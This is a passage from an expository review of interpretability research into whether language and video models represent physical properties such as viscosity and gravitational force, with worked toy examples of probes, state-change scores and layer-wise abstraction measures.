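Two further results suggest that the model does more than match words that tend to occur together. Shuffling the words of a description affected its predictions, although a simple count of which words occur near each other doesn't depend on their order. The researchers also gave the model a misleading example that paired a random string with the description it would later have to name. With no other examples, the model repeated the string. As they added correct examples for other concepts, it increasingly gave the proper word instead.

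Llama's internal representations also partly matched human judgements based on sight. People looked at pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. Predictions from Llama's hidden states agreed with their choices 52% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. FastText, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, agreed 43% of the time, so much simpler word statistics gave more than half of the improvement over guessing. The result shows that text contains a good deal of perceptual structure, but it gives less support to the claim that large models need something beyond co-occurrence to recover it.

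None of this would satisfy someone who thinks meaning requires contact with the world. But it does weaken the inference that a model trained only on text has no physical concepts, because text preserves some of the relations that people learn from physical experience.

### Viscosity from video

If language models fall short because they lack sensory input, models that process images should do better on viscosity. Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, using videos of a column of liquid falling onto a surface and spreading. A more viscous liquid spreads more slowly when the column's width, speed and density are held constant. Some videos came from a physics simulator. Others showed real liquids poured through a funnel from a fixed height, with viscosities from 1.2 for coffee to 225 for maple syrup, on a scale where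 water is about 1.

The researchers tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL-Max, three multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. The tasks were to identify which of two videos showed the more viscous liquid and to estimate the viscosity in a single video. For comparison, the researchers measured the spreading area directly and calculated viscosity from its growth. They also trained a small readout on the frozen features of V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video without labels.

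| Method | Comparing, simulated | Comparing, real | Estimating, simulated | Estimating, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement of spreading | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| V-JEPA 2 with trained readout | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.48 | 0.95 | −0.06 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-Max | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.02 |

The comparison scores are AUROCs, where guessing gives 0.5. The estimation scores are correlations with the true viscosity, where 0 means no linear relationship. The simulated scores come from videos in the same style as the readout's training videos.

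The language models compared the viscosities of real liquids almost perfectly but did not do much better than chance on simulated ones, although the way a liquid spreads reveals its viscosity in both cases. Zhan and colleagues suspect that the models recognise the type of liquid and rely on what they associate with it, making little use of its motion. Those associations don't help with the simulated liquids, which have no familiar identity. Their explanation would be a form of the co-occurrence explanation, in which a picture of syrup prompts the association instead of the word "syrup".

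Another possible explanation is that simulated videos look strange to models that have mostly seen real ones. A real liquid with a misleading appearance, such as water with a clear thickener, would help separate the two explanations. A model that relies on recognition should call it thin, while one that uses the liquid's motion should call it thick.

So visual input contains information about viscosity, but these general-purpose models did not reliably extract it. V-JEPA 2 did far better on the simulated videos, though only with a readout trained on 10,000 labelled simulations, while the language models had at most a few examples in the prompt. The language models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

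An older experiment tested GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, without showing it the liquids. In *Vision-Language Model-based Physical Reasoning for Robot Liquid Perception*, Lai, Gao and Lam (2024) had a robot shake bottles of ten household liquids, including honey, milk and olive oil, and record the twisting force on its wrist as the liquid settled. Viscous liquids stop sloshing sooner, so their force plots flatten out faster. The researchers showed GPT-4V two of these plots side by side and asked which liquid was more viscous.

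The model was right in 66% to 68% of cases, and in 77% to 80% when the prompt described the patterns that thin and thick liquids produce. The plots did not identify the liquids, so associations with the word "honey" could not have helped. The model must have connected a pattern of motion with viscosity at least some of the time. But ten liquids make only 45 pairs, and the model got the higher scores only when the researchers supplied the physical rule.

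### Accurate orbits and the wrong forces

A shortage of sensory data can't explain every failure of this kind. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer directly on physical measurements, the positions of planets over time. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's motion follows from the gravitational force on it,

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Force plays the part that viscosity plays in the honey question, since it determines what happens but appears in neither the input nor the output.

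The model had 109 million parameters and learned from 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted positions in new systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. Vafa and colleagues then trained it a little further on examples of the forces. They reasoned that a model that already relied on Newtonian mechanics should learn the correct law from limited data. They used symbolic regression, an automated search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find which law the model's force predictions followed.

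The formulas were wrong and differed between samples of solar systems. One made force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law in all five samples, so the task was possible with the right information.

One objection is that a light planet follows the same orbit whatever its mass, so the model could not work out the planet's mass, and therefore the force, from positions alone. The researchers partly addressed this by including two labelled points from each test system in the extra training data, which in principle fixes the mass term and leaves only the dependence on distance. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, but its implied law was also wrong, with force falling exponentially with distance.

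The same paper suggests what such models may learn instead. Models trained on moves in the board game Othello often reconstructed the board incorrectly, but the legal moves on the incorrect board matched those on the real one, so the models had kept enough of the board to predict the next move. By analogy, a language model might keep enough about honey to produce "slow" in familiar contexts without a representation of viscosity that works in others. Although the Othello models' representations were incomplete, training on moves still helped them answer new questions about the board. The transformer trained on moves identified which colour had more pieces 96% of the time, compared with 75% for an untrained one given the same extra examples.

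Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models of mid-2025. Each model received a planet's coordinates at 450 points in time, along with the force at ten of them, and had to fill in the other forces. The researchers told the models that the planet was orbiting a sun, but not that the missing numbers were forces. In the paper's printed prompt, the planet's squared distance from the sun is about 728 at a point where the force is 2.91 × 10⁻⁵, and about 657 at the last point. The inverse-square law therefore gives a force of about 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ at the last point (2.91 × 10⁻⁵ × 728/657).

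Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law presumably appeared many times in the training data of all three models. This suggests that models can reproduce a law but fail to use it where it applies. The evidence is weak, because the test covered only five solar systems and required hundreds of numerical answers in one reply.

### Small changes that bring the forces back

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit model failed because of how its designers set it up, and that three small changes are enough for a transformer to represent force.

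The first problem was the format of the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, each with its own token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring bins are as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the model has to learn from data which positions are close together. It learned this only partly, and the best linear readout of position from its token vectors had an R² of 0.86, too imprecise for calculating distances and hence forces. In a simpler experiment with waves, doubling the number of bins required a little more than twice as much data for an equally good map.

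Continuous coordinates avoid this problem, but small errors build up as the model predicts one step after another, and the predicted planet may end up in the sun. Adding random noise to the positions during training made the model more robust. With the noise level tuned, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins.

The last change, to how much of the past the model could see, mattered most for force. If a is the planet's acceleration, which is the force divided by its mass, then for a short time step Δt

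r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²,

where r(t) is now the planet's position at time t. Two positions and the force are therefore enough to predict the next position. When Liu and colleagues limited the model to two positions, a linear probe could read the force from its hidden states with an R² of about 0.999. With 100 positions, this fell to about 0.9. The longer history instead gave an almost perfect readout of the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse, with an R² of about 0.998.

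The model with a long history seems to have fitted an ellipse and continued along it. It also made better predictions than the model that represented force, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. This supports the sceptic's view, since language models usually see long contexts and their training rewards accurate prediction regardless of method. But the model had still represented a measurable property of the orbit that appears in neither the input nor the output. That property was the length of the ellipse's axis, whereas a physicist would have looked for force first.

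The reply narrows the dispute but does not settle it. Liu and colleagues used the same central mass for every orbit, so force depends only on position, while Vafa and colleagues varied the masses. By the equation above, a model limited to two positions can hardly predict well without computing something equivalent to acceleration, so the restriction nearly guarantees the result. Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a model uses the force correctly in a new task, which it might not do even if a probe can read the force.

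### Replacing honey with an invented liquid

An invented liquid removes the associations that come with the word "honey". A prompt could say that a spoon stands upright in a liquid called velm and that velm forms a mound when poured. If the prompt then asked whether velm or water would spill more slowly from a tipped jar, a model that relied only on links from the names of liquids would have to guess. Most current models would probably answer "velm", given how well Llama 3 named real concepts from their descriptions. But that wouldn't refute the sceptic, because people say "a spoon stands upright in it" about thick liquids, and the description could trigger "thick" and "slow" directly.

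A better version makes the usual associations useless or misleading. A steel bead takes ten seconds to sink through a glass of velm. A plastic bead of the same size, only slightly denser than the liquid around it, takes ten seconds to sink through an equally deep glass of a second invented liquid, dosk. Both liquids are as dense as water. By Stokes's law for small, slowly sinking spheres,

η = 2(ρ_bead − ρ_liquid) · g · R² / 9v,

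where η is viscosity, ρ is density, g is the acceleration due to gravity, R is the bead's radius and v its speed. With beads of 1 mm radius, glasses 10 cm deep, and bead densities of 7.8 and 1.1 times that of water, velm has a viscosity of about 1.5 Pa·s and dosk about 0.02 Pa·s. Velm is much thicker, because it slows a heavy bead as much as dosk slows one that barely sinks at all.

Researchers could then change only the time that the plastic bead takes:

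| Plastic bead's time in dosk | Liquid that "slow" suggests | More viscous liquid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | neither | velm |
| 1 minute | dosk | velm |
| 1 hour | dosk | dosk |

The model should have to answer immediately, because the test is about what its layers compute, and a model that can write out its reasoning might apply Stokes's law in writing. If it only links words, it should choose more or less arbitrarily in the ten-second version and choose dosk in the other two. If it works out viscosity from the behaviour described, it should choose dosk only in the version where the plastic bead takes an hour, and velm in the other two.

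## The view that physical knowledge shows in changes between states

The bead test changes one number in a question and checks whether the answer changes in the physically correct way. Researchers can test hidden states the same way. If a model has learned how viscosity affects a sinking bead, its hidden state should move in one direction when the prompt makes the liquid thicker and in the opposite direction when it makes the liquid thinner, even if no lens finds the word "viscosity" in either state.

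Markus Buehler makes the main case for this view in *Reading and Steering Representations of Materials-Science Mechanisms in an Open-Weight Language Model* (2026). He studied Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model from Google, and concluded that physical relationships were easier to see in controlled changes between hidden states than in the states themselves. The work covers mechanisms (the processes that explain why a material behaves as it does) and constitutive laws. It isn't specifically about viscosity, so the beads and jars below are illustrations.

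### Reading mechanisms from single states

Buehler first translated single hidden states into words, using both a direct readout, which presumably works like the logit lens, and the Jacobian lens. He applied both methods to 50 material descriptions held out for testing. An invented example of such a description is "Under a steady load in a hot engine, the blade grows slightly longer every month." The mechanism in this example is creep, the slow deformation of a solid under constant stress.

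A Jacobian lens depends on the sample of text used to fit it, so a concept could rank highly by accident. Buehler fitted three lenses independently, and they reproduced one another's concept rankings. He also tested whether the readouts were informative with the name of the mechanism removed. For the engine blade, the list might keep "slow", "heat" and "stretch" but leave out "creep". Such lists from the two readouts were enough to identify 9 of 10 families of mechanisms without access to the right answers. Random guessing would identify about one.

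This result fits the first view, because words for the mechanism's effects appear in the model's middle layers before it gives an answer. It also fits the sceptic's view, because the description of the blade already mentions a load, heat and slow growth, and a simple count of which words occur together would probably connect those clues with "stretch". To show that the layers had added anything, the readouts would have to beat a method that uses only the words of the description. Li and colleagues require this comparison for any learned representation.

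The lack of order in a readout is a particular problem for physical laws. For honey on a warm shelf, a readout of "temperature", "thick" and "less" could mean either that heat makes honey less thick or that thickness makes it less hot.

### A grouping that numbers could explain

Buehler next compared the hidden states from 72 prompts. States from prompts about the same mechanism tended to lie close together, which looks like evidence that the model organises materials by their physics.

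He then checked the graph of neighbours and found that numerical comparison explained the grouping equally well. Numerical comparison might also explain how models answer questions that state two viscosities in pascal-seconds.

An invented example shows how the two explanations can become entangled. Suppose that some prompts concern sinking beads and others concern stretching wires, and that each asks the model to choose between two samples with different numbers. The first entry of the hidden state depends on whether the larger or the smaller number is correct, and the second on the mechanism:

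| Prompt | Larger number is correct | Smaller number is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Beads | (3, 1) | (−3, 1) |
| Wires | (3, −1) | (−3, −1) |

When all four kinds of prompt are included, each state is closest to the one with the same numerical comparison, at a distance of 2, while the other state with the same mechanism is 6 away. But if the larger number is always correct for beads and the smaller for wires, only (3, 1) and (−3, −1) remain. The prompts then form two groups that match the mechanisms exactly, even though the numerical comparison accounts for 90% of the squared distance between them.

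Buehler's audit shows that these prompts can't distinguish a physical grouping from a numerical one, so the model may still have a physical grouping. The audit is a reason to trust the rest of the paper a little more, because he could have reported the neighbourhoods as a success.

### Subtracting one hidden state from another

Buehler next compared prompts that were identical except for the direction of one physical input. Let x⁺ be a prompt in which the input rises and x⁻ the same prompt with the input falling. The state change after layer ℓ is

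Δhₗ = hₗ(x⁺) − hₗ(x⁻).

The topic, the wording of the law and the format of the answer are the same in both prompts, so most of their contribution cancels. Some remains because the layers are nonlinear and can process the same sentence differently depending on the input.

The question is then whether Δhₗ follows the constitutive law given in the prompt. Under a direct law, the output rises when the input rises. Under an inverse law, it falls. Under a neutral law, the input makes no difference to the output. If u is a direction in hidden-state space that stands for "the output rises", a simple score is

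s = u · Δhₗ,

which should be positive for a direct law, about zero for a neutral one and negative for an inverse one.

Stokes's law contains all three cases. A small bead released in a liquid speeds up until the drag on it balances its weight minus its buoyancy:

6πηRv = (4/3)πR³(ρ_bead − ρ_liquid)g

Solving for v gives the formula from the bead test again, rearranged for the terminal speed:

v = 2(ρ_bead − ρ_liquid) · g · R² / 9η

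The speed is inversely proportional to the viscosity η, so doubling the viscosity halves the speed. The steel bead from the earlier example sinks at about 1 cm per second through velm, which has a viscosity of 1.5 Pa·s, and would sink at about 0.5 cm per second if the viscosity were 3 Pa·s. The radius R follows a direct law, and doubling it quadruples the speed. The bead's colour isn't in the equation, so its law is neutral. Strictly speaking, Stokes's law combines a constitutive law, that shear stress is proportional to shear rate, with a balance of forces, but this doesn't affect the method.

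Suppose that a prompt supplies the rule "a bead's speed is inversely proportional to the liquid's viscosity", adds that the viscosity doubles or halves, and asks whether the bead sinks faster or slower. Two other versions replace the rule with "does not depend on" or with an invented reversal, "directly proportional to". Hidden states that follow the supplied rule might look like this, with made-up numbers and u = (0, 1):

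| Supplied law | Viscosity doubles | Viscosity halves | State change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stokes's law (inverse) | (2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (4, −2) | −2 |
| No effect (neutral) | (2, 0) | (−2, 0) | (4, 0) | 0 |
| Reversed law (direct) | (2, 1) | (−2, −1) | (4, 2) | 2 |

The first entry of the state change is 4 in every row. It comes from the difference between "doubles" and "halves" and does not depend on the law. The second entry contains the effect of the law. Subtracting the first row's state change from the last row's removes the effect of the wording and leaves (0, 4), which reflects only the difference in what happens to the bead.

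Under Stokes's law, the score is negative whether the model follows the prompt or recalls the real law from training. The reversed law separates these two explanations. A model that merely links "doubles" with "faster" would give a positive score under all three laws:

| What determines the state change | Stokes's law | No effect | Reversed law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law in the prompt | negative | zero | positive |
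| The real law, recalled from training | negative | negative | negative |
| "Doubles" suggests "faster" | positive | positive | positive |

### The test on 60 laws

Buehler applied the method to 60 "frozen" relations, which presumably means he fixed the list before running the test. Forty were directional, so the other 20 were neutral. The state changes put direct, neutral and inverse laws in the right order and had the correct orientation for 39 of the 40 directional laws. Lexical controls, which check whether wording alone could produce the result, were near chance.

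A model guessing at random would get 39 or more of the 40 laws right about once in 27 billion attempts. The model's accuracy on new laws of the same kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 87% to nearly 100%. Both figures assume that the laws are independent. If many of them share phrases such as "inversely proportional to", the model may need to handle only a few sentence patterns, and the 40 laws would then amount to far fewer than 40 separate tests.

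The result does rule out one simple version of the sceptic's view. Let x be +1 if the input rises and −1 if it falls, and let L be +1 for a direct law and −1 for an inverse law. The correct outcome is the product L · x. Suppose that the model instead adds up a separate association for each phrase, f(L) for the law and g(x) for the input. The change from a falling to a rising input is then

[f(L) + g(1)] − [f(L) + g(−1)] = g(1) − g(−1),

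which is the same for both kinds of law. A model of this sort could orient all the direct laws correctly or all the inverse ones, but never both. With equal numbers of each it would get 20 of 40. So a fixed score for each word, like the one that ranked honey above water in the previous section, can't explain 39 correct. The model has to combine the input with the law.

This combination doesn't have to involve much physics. The rule that the opposite of up is down is as much about language as about materials, and someone who had never heard of viscosity could apply "inversely proportional" correctly.

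### Pushing the answer towards or away from the physics

A state change could follow the law without affecting the answer. To test for an effect, Buehler altered selected internal representations in both directions and measured the probability of each answer. In all 12 matched cases, the intervention shifted the probabilities in the intended direction, towards or away from the physically appropriate outcome.

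In the toy example, a prompt with Stokes's law and doubled viscosity has the state (2, −1). If the unembedding rows are (0, 1) for "faster" and (0, −1) for "slower", the scores are −1 and 1, so "slower" gets 88% of the probability shared between the two. Adding (0, −0.5) to the state raises this to 95%, and adding (0, 0.5) lowers it to 73%, but the model answers "slower" each time. A shift in probability shows that the edited representation affects the answer, but it is a weaker result than the swap from "spider" to "ant", which replaced one answer with another.

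If each case were equally likely to go either way, 12 successes out of 12 would occur by chance once in 4,096 attempts. The interventions also work in both directions, but this adds less evidence than it may seem to. The model responds almost linearly to a small enough edit, so an edit that raises a probability will lower it when reversed. This isn't guaranteed for larger edits.

The last experiment used activation patching. Buehler inserted hidden states from counterfactual prompts into other runs, where they transferred opposing decision signals across mechanisms and answer formats. To illustrate, one could take the state from a prompt in which a bead slows down and insert it into a prompt about a wire under an increasing load, where the model must choose A for "stretches more" or B for "stretches less". If the patch makes B more likely, the state contained something like "less" in a form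 that the rest of the model could use for a different question.

The transfer across formats is good evidence that the signal isn't just a prediction of the next word, because a state that only favoured the token "slower" wouldn't help answer a question that requires a letter. The transfer across mechanisms suggests that the signal is general, but if the same signal works for a bead in syrup and a wire under load, it can't represent viscosity itself.

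### A general signal for "more" and "less"

The state change might track a general signal that the output rises or falls, which the model computes from the law and the input together. It doesn't simply track the increase in the input, since that would have the same sign for direct and inverse laws. All of Buehler's results seem compatible with a general signal of this kind, including the success on 39 laws, the steering and the transfer between mechanisms.

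A signal like that would still be interesting because it is more abstract than an association between the words "thick" and "honey." It depends on the relationship between the input's direction and the law, and the model can express it in more than one format. But it represents the direction of an effect, while the first view requires a representation of the property that produces the effect.

A comparison with laws that have no physical content would help. A prompt might describe a card game in which a player's points are inversely proportional to the number of cards in hand, and then specify that this number doubles. If u, fitted on materials, gives the same negative score for the card game, the method has found general reasoning about quantities. A clear score for beads and a weak one for cards would suggest that the model treats physical relationships differently from other relationships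 between quantities.

Regular differences between hidden states can also come from something less interesting than meaning. *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) argues that models look up facts in a prompt by the order in which the prompt mentions them. For two questions about facts in positions p and p′, its hypothesis is that

hₗ(question about p′) − hₗ(question about p) = a_p′ − a_p,

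where a_p depends only on the position and not on the names or the contents. Reordering the facts should therefore change the difference between the states, while a paraphrase that keeps the order should not. The paper tests its predictions on new sets of words, so it doesn't rely on vectors that happened to suit particular names.

A physics prompt that always offers "faster or slower" has the same weakness, because a state change that seems to represent "slower" might represent "the second option". Researchers could check by reversing the order, which should leave a genuine signal about the bead unchanged. Buehler's transfer across answer formats makes this explanation less likely, though that depends on whether the formats also changed the order of the options.

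### Supplied laws and recalled laws

To answer the honey question, the model must already have learned that honey is thicker than water and that thick liquids pour slowly, because the question doesn't state a law. Buehler's test of state changes shows a different skill, applying a law given in the prompt.

If a prompt states a true law, such as that honey becomes thinner as it warms, the model could use either the prompt or what it learned in training, and both would produce the same state change. To separate the two, the prompt must state a law that contradicts training, such as that honey thickens with heat. A state change that follows this false law would show that the model used the prompt, while one that follows the true law would show that it relied on training.

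To test recall directly, researchers could omit the law from the prompt and say only that a jar of honey moves from the refrigerator to a warm shelf, or the reverse. The prompt would end before describing how the honey pours. If the state change still has the right sign, for honey and for less familiar liquids, the model must have supplied the relationship itself. Liquids that don't follow the usual pattern would be especially informative. Some polymer solutions turn to gel when heated, so "warm means runny" would give the wrong sign.

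### Do states contain less than changes?

Buehler's conclusion that physical relationships are more visible in state changes could suggest that physical knowledge lies in the changes and not in the states. The algebra doesn't support that reading, because

u · Δhₗ = u · hₗ(x⁺) − u · hₗ(x⁻).

Any linear signal in the change must already be in at least one of the two states, but subtracting one state from the other removes the background. Suppose that readings along u average 5 for prompts about beads and −3 for prompts about wires, and that the outcome adds or subtracts 1. The bead readings are then 6 and 4, and the wire readings are −2 and −4. A single threshold at zero would classify every bead as speeding up and every wire as stretching less, but the difference between the two readings is correct in both cases, at 2.

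The third view is therefore mostly a claim about measurement. It explains how a researcher could examine individual hidden states, find only word associations and numerical comparisons, and miss a relationship that was present. It doesn't require a separate store of knowledge that exists only between prompts.

The comparison between states and changes is also slightly biased against states. The 72 prompts about mechanisms couldn't separate physics from numerical comparison, while the 60 laws came with matched prompts designed to remove such confounds. Single states might also have given better results with a better-balanced set of prompts.

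### One small model

This evidence comes from one author and one model, Gemma 4 E4B, which is much smaller than the leading models. Results with the Jacobian lens on GPT-2 showed that findings about hidden states don't always carry over between models. A larger model might represent particular properties where a small one uses a general signal for "more" and "less", or its signal might be even more general.

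Blind identification of mechanisms, a frozen set of 60 relations and three independently fitted lenses help protect against mistakes that a single researcher could easily make. The choice of layer, direction u and successful steering cases can still favour a result, and only replication by someone else would remove that doubt. LAMM, Buehler's laboratory at MIT, has made replication easier by releasing the lenses, a collection of latent vectors and a dataset of mechanism prompts with about 3,050 entries.

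### Two laws in a row

A chain of two laws would test the first and third views, as well as the idea of a general signal. Warming honey lowers its viscosity, and lower viscosity makes a bead sink faster. A prompt could state both laws, change only the honey's temperature and ask about the bead. Researchers would fit one direction for "viscosity rises" and another for "speed rises" on separate prompts, then measure the state change along each.

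Reversing one law at a time gives four combinations. The entries show the expected effect of warming the honey:

| Laws in the prompt | Viscosity reading | Speed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Both real | falls | rises |
| Temperature law reversed | rises | falls |
| Stokes's law reversed | falls | falls |
| Both reversed | rises | rises |

A model that works out viscosity on the way to its answer should match both the viscosity and speed columns. A model that only counts reversals, and concludes that two opposites cancel, could get the speed right in every row without giving a consistent reading for viscosity. A single signal for "more" or "less" would also fail to match both columns, because viscosity and speed change in opposite directions in the first two rows. The exception is a model that uses the signal for viscosity and then overwrites it with the value for speed. In that case, the viscosity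 value should appear at an earlier layer than the speed value.

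## Do representations become more abstract with depth?

Many researchers expect the early layers of every language model to handle the wording of a text, the middle layers to handle concepts, and the late layers to prepare the next word. Representing viscosity in earlier layers than speed would be one example of this order. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens gives readable words from about a third of the way through the layers to shortly before the end, which also fits this picture.

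Researchers don't agree on what "abstract" means. It can mean that a hidden state depends little on wording, so that "the honey hardly flows" and "the honey is thick" produce nearly the same vector. It can also mean that a probe trained on one kind of example works on another, as when a direction that separates thick foods from thin ones also separates thick motor oils from thin ones. Other researchers measure the geometry of the hidden states, such as the number of independent ways in which they vary. A layer can be abstract in one sense and not in another, so studies that seem to disagree may be measuring different things.

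### Four proposed stages

Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) proposed a four-stage version of the common picture in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. They studied models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters from five families, including GPT-2 and Pythia.

In the first stage, detokenization, the model joins tokens into words and names. The early layers attend mostly to nearby tokens, and one attention head in a Pythia model moves information from the first token of a split word to its last. If a tokenizer splits "viscosity", these layers would presumably reassemble it. In the second stage, feature engineering, the model builds features that represent meaning. The researchers trained probes to judge whether two sentences use a word in the same sense. For example, "bank" has different senses in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes were most accurate in the middle layers, where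 next-word predictions read out with the logit lens were still very uncertain, so the features seem to exist before the model turns them into a prediction.

The third stage, prediction ensembling, begins near the model's midpoint, where neurons that promote particular tokens become common. In the last stage, residual sharpening, neurons that suppress tokens predominate and the model finalizes its output.

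Lad and colleagues got the idea for the stages by deleting single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models, or swapping two adjacent ones, without retraining. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original top predictions. Deleting or swapping middle layers did little harm, but deleting or moving the first layer was catastrophic in every model.

This tolerance is surprising if each layer depends on the one before. Suppose that layer A writes a viscosity of 5 into the residual stream, and layer B reads the viscosity and writes a speed equal to its negative. Normally, the speed is −5. After a swap, B runs before A has written the viscosity, so it writes 0. Most swaps in the middle did little harm, so adjacent layers probably don't form such chains often on ordinary text, or else other layers repeat the work. Swapping neighbours wouldn't disrupt a chain whose steps are several layers apart, because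 the steps would stay in order.

### How many dimensions the hidden states fill

The intrinsic dimension of a set of hidden states is the number of coordinates needed to locate each state within the set. It can be much smaller than the thousands of entries in each state. For example, if the states at some layer differed only in how viscous a liquid was, they would lie along a curve, and a single number would locate each one.

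One way to estimate it uses the distances from each state to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂. Doubling a search distance takes in about twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a surface, and about a thousand times as many in ten dimensions. In a high-dimensional space, the second neighbour is therefore usually only slightly farther away than the first. If the points are spread evenly around each state, the ratio μ = r₂ / r₁ has the probability density

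f(μ) = d / μ^(d + 1), for μ ≥ 1,

where d is the dimension. The value of d that makes N observed ratios most likely is

d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N).

Here are invented ratios for four texts from a larger sample, at two layers:

| Text about | μ, early layer | μ, middle layer |
|---|---|---|
| Honey | 1.5 | 1.05 |
| Olive oil | 1.2 | 1.02 |
| Water | 3.0 | 1.25 |
| Syrup | 1.4 | 1.10 |

The logarithms add up to 2.02 in the early layer and 0.39 in the middle layer, so the estimates are 4 / 2.02 ≈ 2 and 4 / 0.39 ≈ 10.

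In *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) used a more general version of this estimator that compares neighbours farther out, because noise dominates at the smallest distances. They applied it to the hidden states of the last token in thousands of 20-token passages, using five models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and 32 layers each. The hidden states had 4,096 entries, but their intrinsic dimension was only in the tens. It peaked between roughly layers 7 and 20 in four of the models and between layers 17 and 23 in OPT. The peak shrank when they shuffled the words of the passages, and in Pythia it grew over the course of training, so the peak seems to reflect something the models learned about language.

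The evidence for abstraction comes from probes, since high dimension alone doesn't show it. Ten unrelated details of spelling would also fill ten dimensions. Across the layers where dimension peaks, a passage's length and particular words became harder to recover. Probes for reversed word pairs, incoherent sentences and implausible orders of events reached their best accuracy, or close to it, in the same layers. These results support a shift from wording to meaning. After the peak, particular words became easier to recover again, but accuracy on meaning mostly stayed level to the end, so the evidence for a later shift back is weaker.

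### Compression in the same layers

Other researchers have found that middle layers compress information, which sounds like the opposite. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured how widely the vectors of a single prompt's tokens spread out. If pᵢ is the share of their total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction, the prompt entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

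Two tokens with the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have an entropy of ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which corresponds to two equally used directions. If a later layer moves both to (1, 1), the entropy falls to zero. In Pythia models, this entropy dipped in the middle layers, more deeply in larger models.

The two findings are compatible because Skean and colleagues compared tokens within a prompt, while Cheng and colleagues compared one token per passage across many passages. The token vectors within a sentence about honey could converge while the vectors for sentences about different subjects spread further apart in more directions.

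Skean and colleagues also tested every layer's output on 32 classification, clustering and ranking tasks that require generalising to new texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain was between 2% and 16%, depending on the model, and the best layer was often near mid-depth. The pattern held for Llama 3, Pythia, BERT and Mamba, which isn't a transformer.

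Their evidence on wording is weaker. They tested whether small changes such as swapped characters left a prompt's representation intact, which is little evidence of whether "runny" and "flows easily" produce similar states. And one of their measures of this stability, LiDAR, was lowest in Pythia's middle layers. Translation is a better test, since it changes nearly every word but keeps the meaning. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review of research comparing language models with the brain, describes multilingual models in which the similarity between languages rose until about three-quarters of the way through the layers and then fell.

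A comparison with image models suggests that the last layers are less abstract because language models are trained to predict the next piece of their input. Skean and colleagues found that in four image models trained in other ways, the representations became steadily more useful up to the final layer. A fifth model, AIM, learned to predict the next patch of an image, and its most useful representations were in the middle layers, as in the language models.

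### A direction that works in new contexts

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, turn generalisation into a precise score. Let u₁ be the average difference between hidden states for thick and thin foods, and u₂ the same difference for motor oils. The abstraction of "thick" is the cosine of the angle between them:

α = u₁ · u₂ / (‖u₁‖ ‖u₂‖).

For the invented vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3), α is 6/10 = 0.6. The score predicts how well a probe trained on foods would work on oils. If the readings for oils are roughly normal with standard deviation σ, the probe's error rate is about

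Φ(−α ‖u₂‖ / 2σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1 the error is about 17%. It would be 6% if the two directions were parallel and 50%, no better than guessing, if they were perpendicular.

For a simplified network whose layers only multiply by matrices, Yang and colleagues derive how α changes with depth. By the end of training, hidden layer ℓ of L has a score given by

arctanh α_ℓ = (1 − ℓ/(L + 1)) · arctanh α_in + (ℓ/(L + 1)) · arctanh α_target,

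where α_in and α_target are the scores of the inputs and of the outputs that the network has to learn. If the inputs score 0.2 and the targets 0.9, three hidden layers score 0.48, 0.68 and 0.82, which is the orderly rise of the common picture. But if the targets are less abstract than the inputs, the same formula gives a steady fall. A language model's target is an exact token, and "thin" and "runny" are different targets even where they mean the same thing, so theory alone doesn't guarantee that its representations become more abstract at every layer.

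The score rose with depth for the concept of shape in DINOv3, an image model. The test on a language model, Gemma 4 E2B, used pairs of words in two languages and covered only the final layer, so it doesn't show how abstraction changes with depth.

### Two peaks in a larger model

Bogdan (2025) tested the idea of a gradual climb more directly in *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, by comparing facts about one object with facts that relate two or four. Bogdan counts a fact as more abstract, roughly, if it connects more objects. The smaller of the two models, Llama-3.2-3b, has 28 layers. In it, features of single objects, such as whether an apple is edible, were easiest to read in layers 2 to 7. Relations between two objects were easiest to read in layers 8 to 12, and four-object analogies in layers 10 to 15. In one relation test that also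 required generalisation, a classifier learned which foods herbivores would eat and then had to judge the same foods for carnivores, or the reverse. It did best at layer 10.

The order was less tidy in Llama-3.3-70b-Instruct, which has 80 layers. Relations and analogies peaked in layers 12 to 16, dipped, and peaked again in layers 25 to 33. Between layers 40 and 70, the amount of relational information in the attention outputs rose and fell from one layer to the next. Successive changes in accuracy had an average correlation of −0.33, so a fall tended to follow a rise.

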